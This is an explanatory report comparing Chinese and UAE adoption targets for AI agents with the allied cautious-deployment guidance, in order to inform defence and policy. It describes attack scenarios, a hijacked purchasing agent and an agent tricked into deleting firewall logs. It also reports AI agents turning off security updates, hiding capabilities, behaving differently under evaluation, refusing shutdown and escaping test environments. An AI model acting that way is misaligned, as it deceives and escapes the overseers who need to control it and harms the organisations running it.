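# National Adoption Quotas and Cautious Deployment Guidance for Autonomous AI Agents

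## What adoption targets, security guidance and autonomous agents are

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and carries out actions through software tools, with limited human involvement. Governments have begun to tell organisations how quickly to adopt such systems, and their advice differs considerably. In August 2025 China's State Council, the country's executive government, published *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, which sets targets for agents and new smart devices to exceed a combined penetration rate of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. On 1 May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with cyber security agencies from the United States (two), Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations to start with low-risk tasks and, until security practices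 and standards mature, to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

The State Council addressed its figures to provincial governments and national ministries. It only encourages companies to build AI into their plans. It sets no adoption level for individual companies and no penalty for falling short, so for private firms in China the 70% figure is a target rather than a quota.

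### From answering to acting

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. An agent adds parts to such a model, which the six agencies list as external tools, external data sources, memory and a planning workflow. An agent also needs permissions, meaning the accounts and access rights that let it change things in other software. Chinese regulators similarly define agents as systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", according to *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

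A company might use an agent to approve purchases. When an office manager asks for forty laptops, the agent reads the request, looks up the department's budget in the finance system, checks its memory for earlier orders, asks suppliers for quotes, picks one, files the approval and sends the payment. At each step, the model receives the result from the last tool and chooses what to do next. A chatbot given the same request would only recommend a supplier, and the person who read the recommendation and placed the order might catch a mistake. The agent may have already sent the payment before anyone checks its choice.

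An attacker can also take over an agent's permissions. The six agencies describe a scenario involving almost exactly this system. A company wants its purchasing agent to work without friction, so it grants the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents come to trust the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all the agent's permissions, including the ability to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each step. Security specialists call this pattern a "confused deputy". The scenario is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often such attacks happen, but it illustrates why the agencies care so much about access.

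Their main remedy is *least privilege*, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs, for only as long as it needs it. A purchasing agent might be allowed to read quotes and create orders below a spending limit, with credentials that expire when the job ends, so the attacker in the scenario would gain much less access.

*Reversibility* is the degree to which people can undo an agent's action, or the decision to deploy the agent, at acceptable cost. The company can cancel a laptop order before the supplier ships it, but it may never recover a payment to a fraudster. Even when every order can be cancelled, switching the agent off is expensive if the company has let its purchasing clerks go and built other systems around the agent's output.

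*Staged deployment* means widening an agent's tasks, access and independence step by step, with each step depending on the results of earlier ones. The purchasing agent might spend its first months drafting orders for a human to sign, then approve stationery orders on its own, and move on to laptops only if its record with stationery is good. If its record is bad, it should go back a step. Widening access on fixed dates, whatever the results, is weaker than staged deployment.

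### Targets, quotas and guidance

An *adoption target* is a government's goal for how widely a technology should be used by a given date, expressed as a number. It becomes a *quota* when a named party must meet it or face a consequence. The same number can be a quota for one party and only a target for another, depending on who is held accountable for meeting it.

The United Arab Emirates' target is closer to a quota than China's. The UAE government wants to move half of its sectors, services and operations to agents within two years. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, it will assess ministers, directors general and whole entities partly on how well and how quickly they adopt the change, so ministers have a personal stake in the result. A private company that sells to a ministry has no target of its own, though it will probably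 notice the pressure on its customer. China's State Council document states no consequence for missing its 70% target, but provincial officials who expect superiors to judge local results may well treat it as binding.

*Cautious guidance* is official advice to deploy agents in steps, starting with low-risk tasks, with limited access and human approval of serious actions. The six agencies recommend these practices but attach no penalty to ignoring them. A private firm will therefore often face an adoption target and security advice that are both unenforced, and what it does will depend on other influences, such as subsidies, customers, rivals, its own managers and the fear of a breach.

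A *penetration rate* is the share of a population, such as firms, people, devices or tasks, that uses a technology. The figure means little unless the population and the definition of use are stated. Xinhua's *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026) cites the Shaqiu think tank, which found that the share of Chinese enterprises using agents rose from 17.3% at the end of 2024 to 40.3% in the first half of 2026. It also cites a global survey by the consultancy KPMG, in which 88% of organisations were incorporating agents into their systems. The surveys covered different populations, and "using" an agent is a different test from "incorporating" one, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese firms lag. Neither number measures progress towards the Chinese State Council's 70% target, which covers smart devices as well as agents.

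### How many, how much and how fast

People arguing about adoption often conflate three questions: how many organisations use agents (*breadth*), how much the agents may do without a human (*authority*), and how quickly that authority grows (*pace*).

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 400 have a purchasing agent that drafts orders for a manager to sign. If 300 more companies install the same agent under the same rule, breadth, as measured by a penetration rate for firms, rises from 40% to 70%, but no agent gains any authority. If the original 400 instead let their agents pay invoices of any size, the penetration rate stays at 40%, even though a single error or break-in can now cost far more.

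Real deployments differ in the same way. A ZTE vice president told Xinhua that more than 80 agents at a company factory in Nanjing decide which box goes to which point on the production line and when. At the dairy producer Mengniu, an agent asks farm workers about a sick cow's symptoms and suggests a diagnosis. A survey of enterprises would count both companies as users of agents, although ZTE has handed over decisions and Mengniu, as far as the account goes, receives suggestions. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the China Center for Information Industry Development, told Xinhua that agents are still too unreliable for long tasks, which limits their use in core operations. If Zhong is right, much of the rise from 17.3% to 40.3% could come from companies adopting agents without giving them much authority.

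Government targets usually concern how widely agents are adopted, while cautious guidance mostly limits what agents are allowed to do and how quickly they are deployed. In principle, a country could therefore meet a high target with closely limited agents, and a company could satisfy both the officials who set targets and those who issue guidance by putting an agent with limited authority in every department.

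Targets and guidance overlap, though. The UAE wants agents for "autonomous execution and decision-making", which points towards giving agents more authority as well as using them more widely. Any target with a deadline also puts some pressure on pace, because a company that starts late has less time for trial stages. The six agencies also address breadth. They suggest that organisations first consider simpler ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes, and they would keep agents away from sensitive tasks. An organisation that followed this advice might end up with no agents in some departments, which would count against it under a target that measures departments.

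### Promotion and caution on both sides

The documents show caution in China as well as in the West. On 8 May 2026, a week after the allied guidance, three Chinese authorities issued their own rules for agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full translation. The authorities call for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may take, decisions that need the user's authorisation and decisions the agent may take alone, with the user keeping the final say over all of them. For a purchasing agent, that could mean a human signs any new supplier contract, a manager authorises large payments, and the agent reorders printer paper by itself. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where agents may operate, and may require filing, testing and product recalls.

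The same authorities also promote agents in the same text. They name 19 application scenarios, including an agent that manages public tendering and bidding from end to end. The Chinese document thus promotes agents for purchasing, which the allied document uses as a cautionary example. The two positions are compatible, strictly speaking, because the six agencies object to the excessive access and not to purchasing itself, but they start from different assumptions. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official names privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control as risks, and in the same answer cites the 70% figure as a "phased target".

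Chinese bodies have since added more safety material. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, lists excessive authorisation and hijacked credentials among the risks of agents. It also cites reports of models that refused to shut down or broke out of test environments into outside systems. Like the allied guidance, the framework is not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark, the law scholar Wen Yuheng explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Some Chinese measures treat security as a means to adoption. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*, reported that the new identity system aims to improve security so that more enterprises will use agents. In November 2026, twenty Chinese organisations signed a voluntary pact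 whose commitments include both stronger security defences and faster industrial deployment, according to *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026).

Canadian companies get encouragement to adopt AI from one part of their government and a warning from another. Canada's cyber security centre helped to write the allied guidance. About a month later, Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a plan to raise AI adoption from just over 12% to 60% by 2034, according to Xinhua's *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (2026). The target covers AI in general, not agents in particular. CSPC's *We Should Not Care So Much About AI Adoption Rates* (2026) specifies that it applies to businesses and criticises it as "made for the headlines". Ha (2026), in *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*, found little about safety in the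 plan.

The two approaches still differ in emphasis. Geopolitechs describes the Chinese approach as "deploy first, govern along the way", which seems fair, because the same text sets out both safeguards and 19 places to use agents. The six agencies assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and want controls in place before agents get wider access.

### What the evidence can show

Official texts show what governments asked for, from whom, and with what consequences, but not what companies then did. Economic theory can show whether a firm should favor adopting or waiting when adoption is rewarded but adopting too fast risks a loss. The answers depend on assumptions about what the firm knows and who pays for the damage, and the theory rarely shows how large the effects are.

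Estimating the size of any effects requires looking at earlier programmes. Studies of past state targets for other technologies can show whether the technology spread and whether it was useful afterwards, and studies of rollouts under deadline can show what happened to safety. Both are imperfect guides because agents differ from earlier technologies in ways that may matter.

Tests and field data provide direct evidence about agents. The useful measure is the failure rate, which is the number of failures per stated unit of exposure, such as an action or task. If a country doubles its number of agents, failures can double even if the rate stays the same. The six agencies warn that current test methods only partly capture real-world conditions, so a good test score is weaker evidence than a good record in actual use.

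Case reports, such as those on usage targets inside Amazon and Meta or on Chinese enthusiasm for the open-source agent OpenClaw, show how pressure to adopt affects particular people. They can reveal metric gaming, where staff raise the measured number without achieving what it was meant to track, but not how common it is. The diplomatic record shows what states have signed and proposed. It is poor evidence on whether adoption targets changed what states signed or proposed, because nobody can observe the same negotiations without the targets.

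## What the state adoption targets require and how progress is counted

China's 70% target is one clause in a State Council policy that runs to ten pages in English. The policy has three stages. By 2027, China should meet the 70% target and lead in integrating AI with six fields (science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation). By 2030, the target rises to 90%, and the "intelligent economy" should be a major source of growth. By 2035, China should have "fully entered" an intelligent economy and society. This last stage has no numerical target, so it would be hard to show that China had missed it.

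Smart devices could account for much of the 70%. The State Council's list of these devices includes connected cars, AI-powered phones and computers, robots, home devices and wearables. Someone who replaces an old phone with one that has AI features may therefore count towards the target without using an agent. The category may be even wider, because Xinhua describes the 2030 goal as covering "applications, including AI agents and next-generation smart terminals".

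The State Council also didn't say whether the 70% is a share of people, households, companies or devices. The United States Studies Centre, a research centre at the University of Sydney, noted that China had given no guidance on how it would measure penetration, but expected the short deadline to push institutions into AI projects quickly. That seems right, because officials know the 2027 deadline is close even if they don't know how their progress will be counted.

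The instructions on pace vary by field. The State Council wants "widespread application" of agents and smart devices in sectors such as software, finance, law, logistics and trade, and wants agents used in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers. In government services, AI should advance in a "safe, steady, and orderly fashion". Zhu Keli, founding dean of the China Institute of New Economy, made a similar distinction in Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). Zhu expects mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics to go first, and warns against "a rush to jump on the bandwagon" in education, healthcare and public governance.

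### How China's target reaches a firm

The policy will still affect a private company that ignores the 70% target, through its customers, investors and local officials. The State Council calls for more public funding and long-term investment in AI, and for full use of government procurement. City governments, for example, may now ask their software suppliers for agents.

Another route is pilot bases, shared facilities where companies can test AI on real industrial problems before they pay for it themselves. Xinhua counts more than 30 national bases. The industrial internet company Inspur Yunzhou is building one in Jinan for industrial software and plans 20 demonstration scenarios there.

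In Chinese policy, an "application scenario" is a specific job for a technology, such as inspecting parts or routing parcels. "Opening" a scenario means letting AI suppliers work on it, usually by giving them access to a site, its data or its customers. The State Council wants guidelines for developing scenarios, evaluations of how open they are, and incentives. A port or hospital might therefore earn official credit for giving agents access, possibly well before anyone knows whether the agents work.

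The State Council also asks for better "trial-and-error and fault tolerance management systems", a phrase it doesn't define. In Chinese administration, fault tolerance usually means that officials or managers who try something new in good faith escape punishment if it fails. This could help a careful firm, because a manager who can report a failed pilot without losing a bonus is more likely to stop it. But it also protects a manager who gave an agent too much access too soon. A lot depends on whether the protection covers damage to customers and other outsiders, which the State Council doesn't specify.

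### Ministries, provinces and state enterprises

*Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), issued by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and seven other central bodies, turns the general goal into numerical targets. It calls for 1,000 high-level industrial agents, 500 typical application scenarios, 1,000 benchmark enterprises and 100 high-quality datasets by 2027, with three to five general-purpose models in deep use across manufacturing.

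These numbers are easier to check than the 70% target. They are probably also easier to reach, because government officials decide which agents are "high-level" and which companies are benchmarks, and can loosen the selection criteria if they fall short in late 2027. The numbers are all counts rather than shares, so reaching them would reveal little about the typical factory.

The plan's support measures may matter more to firms than its target totals. The eight bodies encourage local governments to issue "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which reduce what a company pays to build and run AI. They also want to send teams of experts into industrial parks, assess manufacturers' progress, and support app stores for agents. The plan also includes security work on agent registration, identity checks and access management, which the agent rules of May 2026 developed further.

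The government presses state-owned enterprises more firmly than private ones. MIIT and its partners encourage enterprises under the central government to go first, develop industrial agents and offer suppliers large-scale scenarios. China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026) reports that Zhang Yuzhuo, who chairs the commission that supervises these companies, urged them to provide computing infrastructure and promote AI across sectors. Party and government bodies appoint the companies' leaders, so requests from those bodies can influence the companies even without a numerical target or a penalty.

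Provincial-level governments have started to write the national figure into their own plans. Chongqing, a southwestern municipality that ranks as a province, issued its plan in July 2026. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) keeps the national 90% rate for 2030, although the State Council had told regions to tailor the policy to local conditions. It also adds a local goal for the core industries of the intelligent economy to exceed 250 billion yuan.

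Chongqing addressed its plan to district and county governments and told them to carry it out. County officials there therefore have a 90% target from their direct superior, but the plan still does not specify what the 90% is a share of. Counting phones might be the easiest way for them to show progress.

### The UAE programme

The UAE's target covers a much smaller population, its own federal government, and specific officials are responsible for meeting it. Dubai Media Office reported in April 2026 that Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president, would oversee the programme and that Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, would chair the taskforce running it. The rollout is to proceed in phases, with continuous assessment of performance and impact. As described, the plan resembles staged deployment, but with a fixed end date.

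The next month, the Cabinet required every ministry and federal entity to form a team under its own minister or head, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The teams are to convert "at least 50 per cent" of federal services and operations, and to set their own targets and indicators for judging the change.

Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Al Gergawi then presented the details to more than 400 senior officials. Half of government services and half of institutional operations should move to agents, the latter through teams for human resources, finance, procurement and internal audit. The six allied agencies use procurement as the setting for their cautionary example of an overprivileged agent. Al Gergawi told the officials that an agent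 is like an extra team member who does tasks "exactly the way you want them done", whereas the allied guidance starts from nearly the opposite assumption.

Some of the programme's other numbers are hard to interpret. One track aims for a 100% improvement in the accuracy and quality of decisions, but a department that already gets 80% of its decisions right can't double that. The government may mean to eliminate errors, or the figure may only express ambition. By November the goal had become a 90% improvement in the quality and accuracy of government outputs, Gokulan (2026) reported in the Gulf News article *UAE's next AI leap*. The same strategy aims to cut the time for government operations by at least half and keep at least 90% of agent systems on secure government infrastructure.

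The assessment of ministers is one reason to consider this closer to a quota than China's 70%. The government also links agent training for all 80,000 federal employees to promotions, appointments and performance evaluation, so ordinary staff are under pressure too. In November the Cabinet went further and ordered every federal entity to connect its services to Mira, an AI assistant that opens to the public in March 2027, on timetables the Cabinet approves, according to Al Bayan's *محمد بن راشد* (2026). Neither China's 70% nor Canada's 60% binds any particular company in this way.

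The UAE target still falls short of a full quota because the government has said it will assess people, but not what score counts as failure or what the consequences of failing are. Each entity's team also sets its own indicators, so a minister worried about a poor assessment could choose easy ones.

In practice, government entities seem to be under pressure to exceed the 50% target. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court each raised their own goal to 75% within two years and created awards for staff who build effective agents, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment*. Al Gergawi and Sheikh Mansour, who are in charge of the programme, head the ministry and the court respectively, so other ministers may find it awkward to stop at 50%. Fifty federal entities also got 90 days to select, design and begin implementing an agent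 service. A small pilot could satisfy that requirement, but 90 days leaves little time to learn from one. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs plans a pilot stage before full launch, but it is unclear whether a poor pilot would delay a launch that counts towards a minister's assessment.

The base of the 50% target has also changed. In April it was sectors, services and operations. By August it was "operations, services, and tasks", according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). Putting one agent into half of all sectors would be fairly easy, whereas handing over half of all tasks would change most federal jobs. The UAE is still better placed than China to calculate a percentage. In September, the Dubai radio station TAG 91.1 reported in *Sheikh Mansour reviews second phase of Agentic AI project* that the first phase had included a survey of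 government services, operations and tasks, so officials should have a list to count against.

A list of services doesn't specify how much each one should count toward a target. For example, a ministry might offer ten services, with licence renewals making up 91% of its transactions and the other nine making up 1% each. If it moves five of the small services to agents, it has moved 50% of its services but only 5% of its transactions. If it moves only licence renewals, those figures are 10% and 91%. A target that counts services rewards the ministry for starting with the small ones. Cautious guidance would recommend roughly the same order if the small ones are also low-risk. A target that counts transactions would reward the ministry for starting with licence renewals, where a mistake could affect the most people.

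### One agent, three percentages

The same problem arises for a company. A firm of 100 staff might install a single customer-service agent. Five support staff use it, and it handles 100 of the 10,000 tasks the firm completes in a month. Adoption is 100% if the unit is firms, 5% if it is staff and 1% if it is tasks. If 70 of the staff carry phones with AI features, a count of people with smart devices gives 70%, the same as before the firm installed the agent.

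In a city with 100 companies of this size, 40 of which had installed the same agent, adoption would be 40% counted by firms, 2% by staff and 0.4% by tasks. A mayor who had to reach 70% of firms would need 30 more companies to install one agent each, which a sales campaign with some vouchers might achieve. Reaching 70% of tasks would require agents to do 175 times as much of the city's work, and companies could hardly manage that without giving them access to payments, contracts and customer records. How far a target conflicts with advice to limit agents' access therefore depends heavily on the unit, which China's State Council did not specify.

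### What the Chinese figures count

Chinese adoption statistics from late 2026 range from about 10% to nearly 100%. The highest official figure is an "overall penetration rate" above 80% for AI in key industries. Xinhua attributed it on 1 December to the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, which coordinates the "AI+" policy. Xinhua did not name the industries or say what counted as penetration.

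Xinhua published the 80% figure alongside remarks by Wang Ruomeng, a commission official, that closely match those at a press conference on 3 November. Two Chinese accounts of that event don't include the figure. CCTV News' *我国人工智能发展速度及应用规模全球领先* (2026) reports Wang's count of more than 56,000 smart factories and his description of agents that review contracts and file customs declarations. Yicai's *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系，细化落实重点行业实施方案* (2026) covers the commission's plans, including a guide to classifying application scenarios. So far, the figure can be traced only to an attribution to the commission.

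Two days after Xinhua's report, the state newspaper Economic Daily printed much lower figures for manufacturing in *数智浪潮重塑千行百业* (2026). Other figures come from surveys by consultancies and recruiters, several of which appear in Xinhua's *Chinese enterprises embrace AI to reshape workplace* (2026). Still others come from an industry report on computing power, which TechNode summarises in *China’s active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026).

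| Figure | Where it comes from | What it counts | Why it isn't the 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | Planning commission, in Xinhua | AI of any kind in "key industries" | Covers more than agents and smart devices; no stated unit |
| 34.2% | Economic Daily | Use of AI in key scenarios at larger manufacturers, first half of 2026 | One sector, AI of any kind |
| 10.6% | Economic Daily | Larger manufacturers using large models to renew their business | One sector, and a large model need not be an agent |
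| 40.3% | Shaqiu think tank, in Xinhua | Enterprises using agents, first half of 2026 | Leaves out devices |
| 81% | KPMG, in Xinhua | Surveyed enterprises with agents in technology or IT functions | Leaves out devices; one type of department |
| 59.7% | Zhaopin and Peking University, in Xinhua | Enterprises that have used "digital employees" to some degree | Leaves out devices; a loose test of use |
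| 97.5% | Zhaopin and partners, in Xinhua | Surveyed professionals who use AI tools weekly | Includes chatbots |
| 4.95 million | Computing power report, in TechNode | Active agents | A total, with no population to divide by |

The 80% figure is hard to reconcile with the manufacturing figures. According to Economic Daily, just over 30% of larger manufacturers used AI at all by the end of September, and manufacturing is surely one of China's key industries. The commission may be counting any line of business in which somebody uses AI, or giving more weight to sectors such as finance where use is common. Either method could make both figures true, but these explanations are guesses until the commission publishes its method.

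The 40.3% of enterprises using agents also seems high if only 10.6% of larger manufacturers have put large models to serious use, since current agents run on such models. Part of the gap could come from service companies, which may adopt faster than factories. Part could come from the test used, since a firm that tried an agent in one office might answer yes to Shaqiu without having renewed its business. Shaqiu's sample may also overrepresent companies with an interest in AI. Xinhua gave no sample size or definition, and two weeks earlier its *에이전트 도입 가속화…산업 현장에 진출하는 ‘디지털 직원’* (2026) gave the same percentages without naming Shaqiu. The rise from 17.3% is probably more trustworthy than the level, provided Shaqiu asked similar firms the same question both times.

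The adoption rate depends heavily on what counts as adoption. In the Zhaopin survey, 59.7% of enterprises have used digital employees to some degree, but only 13.4% have added them to their formal headcount and set performance indicators for them. A government could report either figure as adoption, and neither measures benefit. In KPMG's global survey, 88% of organisations were incorporating agents, but only 24% reported a return on investment across multiple uses of AI.

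The count of 4.95 million agents has a different weakness. It doesn't show how many firms use agents or how much damage a failure could do. In two of Xinhua's own examples, Zhang Qianchao, a 29-year-old entrepreneur in Hangzhou, uses around 80 agents to sell custom baseball caps abroad, and ZTE runs just over 80 at its Nanjing factory. Each adds about 80 to a count of agents and one to a count of firms, although a failure at the factory could presumably do far more damage. The computing power report projects 197 million active agents in China by 2030, about 40 times as many as now, and that could happen with few new firms if existing users keep adding agents. The manufacturing plan's goal of 1,000 agents equals only about one for every 5,000 already active.

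An official indicator would resolve some of this, but as of early December 2026 the government was still quoting the 70% and 90% rates without a published definition. The commission's guide to classifying scenarios might eventually supply categories to count. For now, whether China is on course depends on which statistic is used. It has already passed the 2027 target by the commission's 80% figure, but is about 30 points short by Shaqiu's survey, with roughly a year left.

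## What the cautious guidance asks of firms and how far it binds

The allied guidance of 1 May 2026 recommends more than 100 practices in nearly 30 pages, but sets no penetration rate or deadline. Most of the practices are assigned to the developers who design agents, the vendors who sell them or the operators who run them. A company that buys a purchasing agent is an operator. It can limit the agent's access to its finance system but usually can't redesign the agent, so for some of the practices it can only question the vendor.

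### Five kinds of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners start with *privilege*, the access an agent holds. One example is their purchasing scenario, in which an attacker breaks into a minor tool and gains the power to approve payments. Another, more ordinary example is a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

*Design and configuration* risks come from how a firm puts the system together. In the agencies' example, a customer-support agent relies on a scheduling tool from another company, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who later takes over the tool can still use the old permission to get into customer accounts, and then reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

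The *behaviour* group covers agents that do something their owners never wanted. An agent told to keep a system online as much as possible might turn off security updates, because updates require a restart. The agencies also warn that some AI systems have given false information or hidden what they can do.

*Structural* risks arise when many agents and tools depend on each other. A small fault makes the agents hand the same vague task back and forth until the system slows down. One agent then makes up an answer, and the next accepts it as fact. In a purchasing department, one agent could invent a delivery date and another could cancel the backup order because of it.

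The last group is *accountability*. For example, several agents might together approve a wrong payment while each keeps only a partial log, so nobody can work out which one caused the error. This is a practical problem as well as a legal one, because a firm that can't find the cause doesn't know what to fix.

The risk groups overlap quite a lot. To illustrate behaviour risk, the agencies describe an agent that installs security patches. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. But the agent followed the employee's request, and it could do so only because the company had given it write access to nearly everything. Least privilege would have prevented the damage, as it would in the privilege and configuration examples, but it would do much less about an invented delivery date.

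### A ceiling or a starting point

The agencies' best-known advice is that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which reads like a limit. But in their conclusion they tell organisations to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", which makes low-risk work a starting point.

The detailed advice fits the second reading better. The agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and adding a human when the stakes are high. A firm that only ever gave its agents trivial work would need neither rule. The agencies also open by noting that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, neither of which is a low-risk setting.

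Australia later gave similar advice. In July 2026, after OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told organisations to begin with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". It still encouraged them to keep adopting AI for cyber security, and noted that OpenAI had deliberately left off its usual safeguards for the test. The notice comes from the agency that published the joint guidance, but the other five agencies didn't sign it, so it isn't a formal interpretation of that guidance.

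Neither document defines "low-risk", and risk depends on more than the type of agent. Software that reorders stationery for a law firm is low-risk, but the same software reordering surgical gloves for a hospital is not, because a missed order could delay surgery.

### Staged deployment, step by step

The agencies spread the steps of staged deployment over several chapters. In order, the steps form a loop that a company could follow with its purchasing agent.

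The agencies recommend that firms start by classifying what the agent can do, rating each action by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The ratings below are illustrative.

| Action | Cost of a mistake | Can the firm undo it? | Safeguard at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an order | Small | Yes | Logging |
| Place a stationery order | Small | Usually, before dispatch | Spending limit |
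| Order forty laptops | Large | For a few days | Manager approves |
| Pay an invoice | Up to the full amount | Sometimes | Manager approves |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Very large | Rarely, once money moves | Human phones the supplier, then approves |
| Delete purchasing logs | Large, since it hides other mistakes | No | Agent has no access |

The table omits likelihood because the company has little basis for estimating it before the agent has run. The company can judge from the start that a payment to a fraudster is expensive and hard to recover, but it has to learn from the later steps how often the agent would make one.

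Next the company narrows the agent's access. The agencies suggest restricted connections to other software, a sealed-off test environment, and a separate digital identity for each agent, so that nobody confuses the purchasing agent with the one that handles refunds. Spending limits need care, because if the company caps each order at $1,000 but sets no monthly cap, an agent told to get forty laptops quickly might place forty separate orders, the same kind of loophole as turning off updates to avoid a restart.

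The company then decides which of the agent's actions need human approval. The agencies say designers or operators must make this decision, never the agent. They ask for approval wherever an error would do serious damage, such as when resetting a system or deleting critical records.

While the agent works, the company logs its messages, tool calls and decisions where the agent can't edit them. It compares what the agent reported with what the finance system recorded. It also keeps testing the agent, including with deliberate attacks.

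Finally, it uses those results to expand or reduce the agent's authority. The agencies recommend rules that automatically cut an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and a way to restore an earlier working version. If the stationery orders go well, the agent might place small orders for office furniture, and the loop starts again with new actions to classify.

Human approval may be the weakest part of this. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has been reliable in the past. A manager who has signed 200 correct drafts may barely read the next one. So the good record that justifies giving the agent more authority also makes the human check less effective. The company could test for this by slipping a few wrong drafts into the queue.

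### No threshold for moving up

The agencies tell organisations to use "continuous evaluation" to decide when to widen an agent's scope. They don't specify how many correct orders are enough, what error rate is acceptable or how long a stage should last.

How long a company needs to test an agent depends on the error rate it wants to rule out. If an agent's true error rate is *p*, and its orders are similar and independent, the chance that it completes *n* orders without a mistake is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean orders in a row is about 5%, so a company that sees 300 clean orders can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. At 50 orders a month, 300 orders take six months and 3,000 take five years.

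The right test depends on what an error costs. If a mistake wastes the whole order, a 1% error rate costs an average of 50 cents per $50 stationery order and $400 per $40,000 laptop order. Six months without errors might therefore be plenty for stationery but far too short for laptops.

Even 3,000 clean orders are little evidence about attacks. A fraudster has no reason to target an agent that can only buy pens, but may target it once it can change bank details. The agencies add that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated. For both reasons, a good record at one stage is weaker evidence about the next stage than the arithmetic implies.

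The agencies understandably gave no numbers, since they were writing for banks, power companies and town councils, and any single threshold would have been wrong for most of them. But this omission matters when a firm or ministry also has an adoption target with a deadline. A manager who needs the agent live by December can choose a low threshold, meet it and truthfully report a phased deployment. Security staff can find good arguments against this in the guidance, but they can't cite a minimum threshold from it.

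### China's rules for agents

On 8 May, China's Cyberspace Administration, planning commission and MIIT issued opinions that leave similar gaps, although the state has a larger role in filling them. The opinions define three classes of decision (user only, user-authorised and autonomous) but list no decisions under any of them. Companies, standards bodies or sector regulators still have to settle whether an agent may pay a $200 invoice by itself.

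The opinions are more specific about who supervises what. The strictest measures, including filing and recalls, apply in sensitive sectors. Filing means registering an agent with an authority, and a recall would presumably mean withdrawing the agent or forcing a fix. According to Geopolitechs' translation, for everyday entertainment and office work the authorities rely on companies' own compliance assessments, reporting, online platforms' rules and industry self-regulation.

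A purchasing agent at a furniture maker would probably fall into the lighter group. One at a hospital or a bank might not, but the opinions don't list the sensitive sectors. The best clue to which sectors count is that the authorities support mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security.

Several of these fields are also among the 19 scenarios that the same authorities want to promote, which include medical diagnosis, credit approval, power dispatching, court documents and emergency response, as well as farming advice and tourism. The wording is often careful. Medical agents "assist", for example, and hospitals should "gradually" develop agents that talk to patients before a diagnosis. Still, an organisation that followed the allied guidance literally would keep agents out of most of this work for now, while the Chinese authorities want agents there under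 supervision. Geopolitechs expects the cost of entering a market to rise with the risk of the scenario, because suppliers to hospitals or courts will pay for testing, audits and certification that makers of office software can skip. That seems likely, and it might slow adoption in the fields where errors do the most harm.

#### Legal force so far

The opinions are a policy document, with no penalties and no date of entry into force. Some websites claim that they became enforceable on 15 July 2026, apparently confusing them with China's rules for AI services that simulate human personality and offer continuous emotional interaction, which took effect that day. *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) reported that date in April, and *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (Economic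 Information Daily, 2026) later confirmed it. The confusion may have arisen because those rules and the agent opinions share three issuers.

The follow-up to the opinions has been mostly guidance and self-regulation. On 22 May the standards authorities issued eight technical documents on how agents connect to each other, listed in Han Kun Law Offices' *新法规目录* (2026). These are also guidance, and they do not address how much an agent may do. In July the China Internet Association released a self-regulatory pact on agents and personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). The broader industry pact of November carries out the opinions' section on self-regulation, according to Caijing's *中国信通院、腾讯、蚂蚁、阿里、抖音等共同起草发布智能体发展自律公约* (2026).

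Stricter rules may follow. MIIT plans to strengthen network-access management for devices that run agents, according to China News Service's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026). China already requires phones to have a permit before they connect to public networks, so a condition attached to that permit would bind manufacturers in a way the opinions do not. The State Council's 2026 work plan also calls for faster AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

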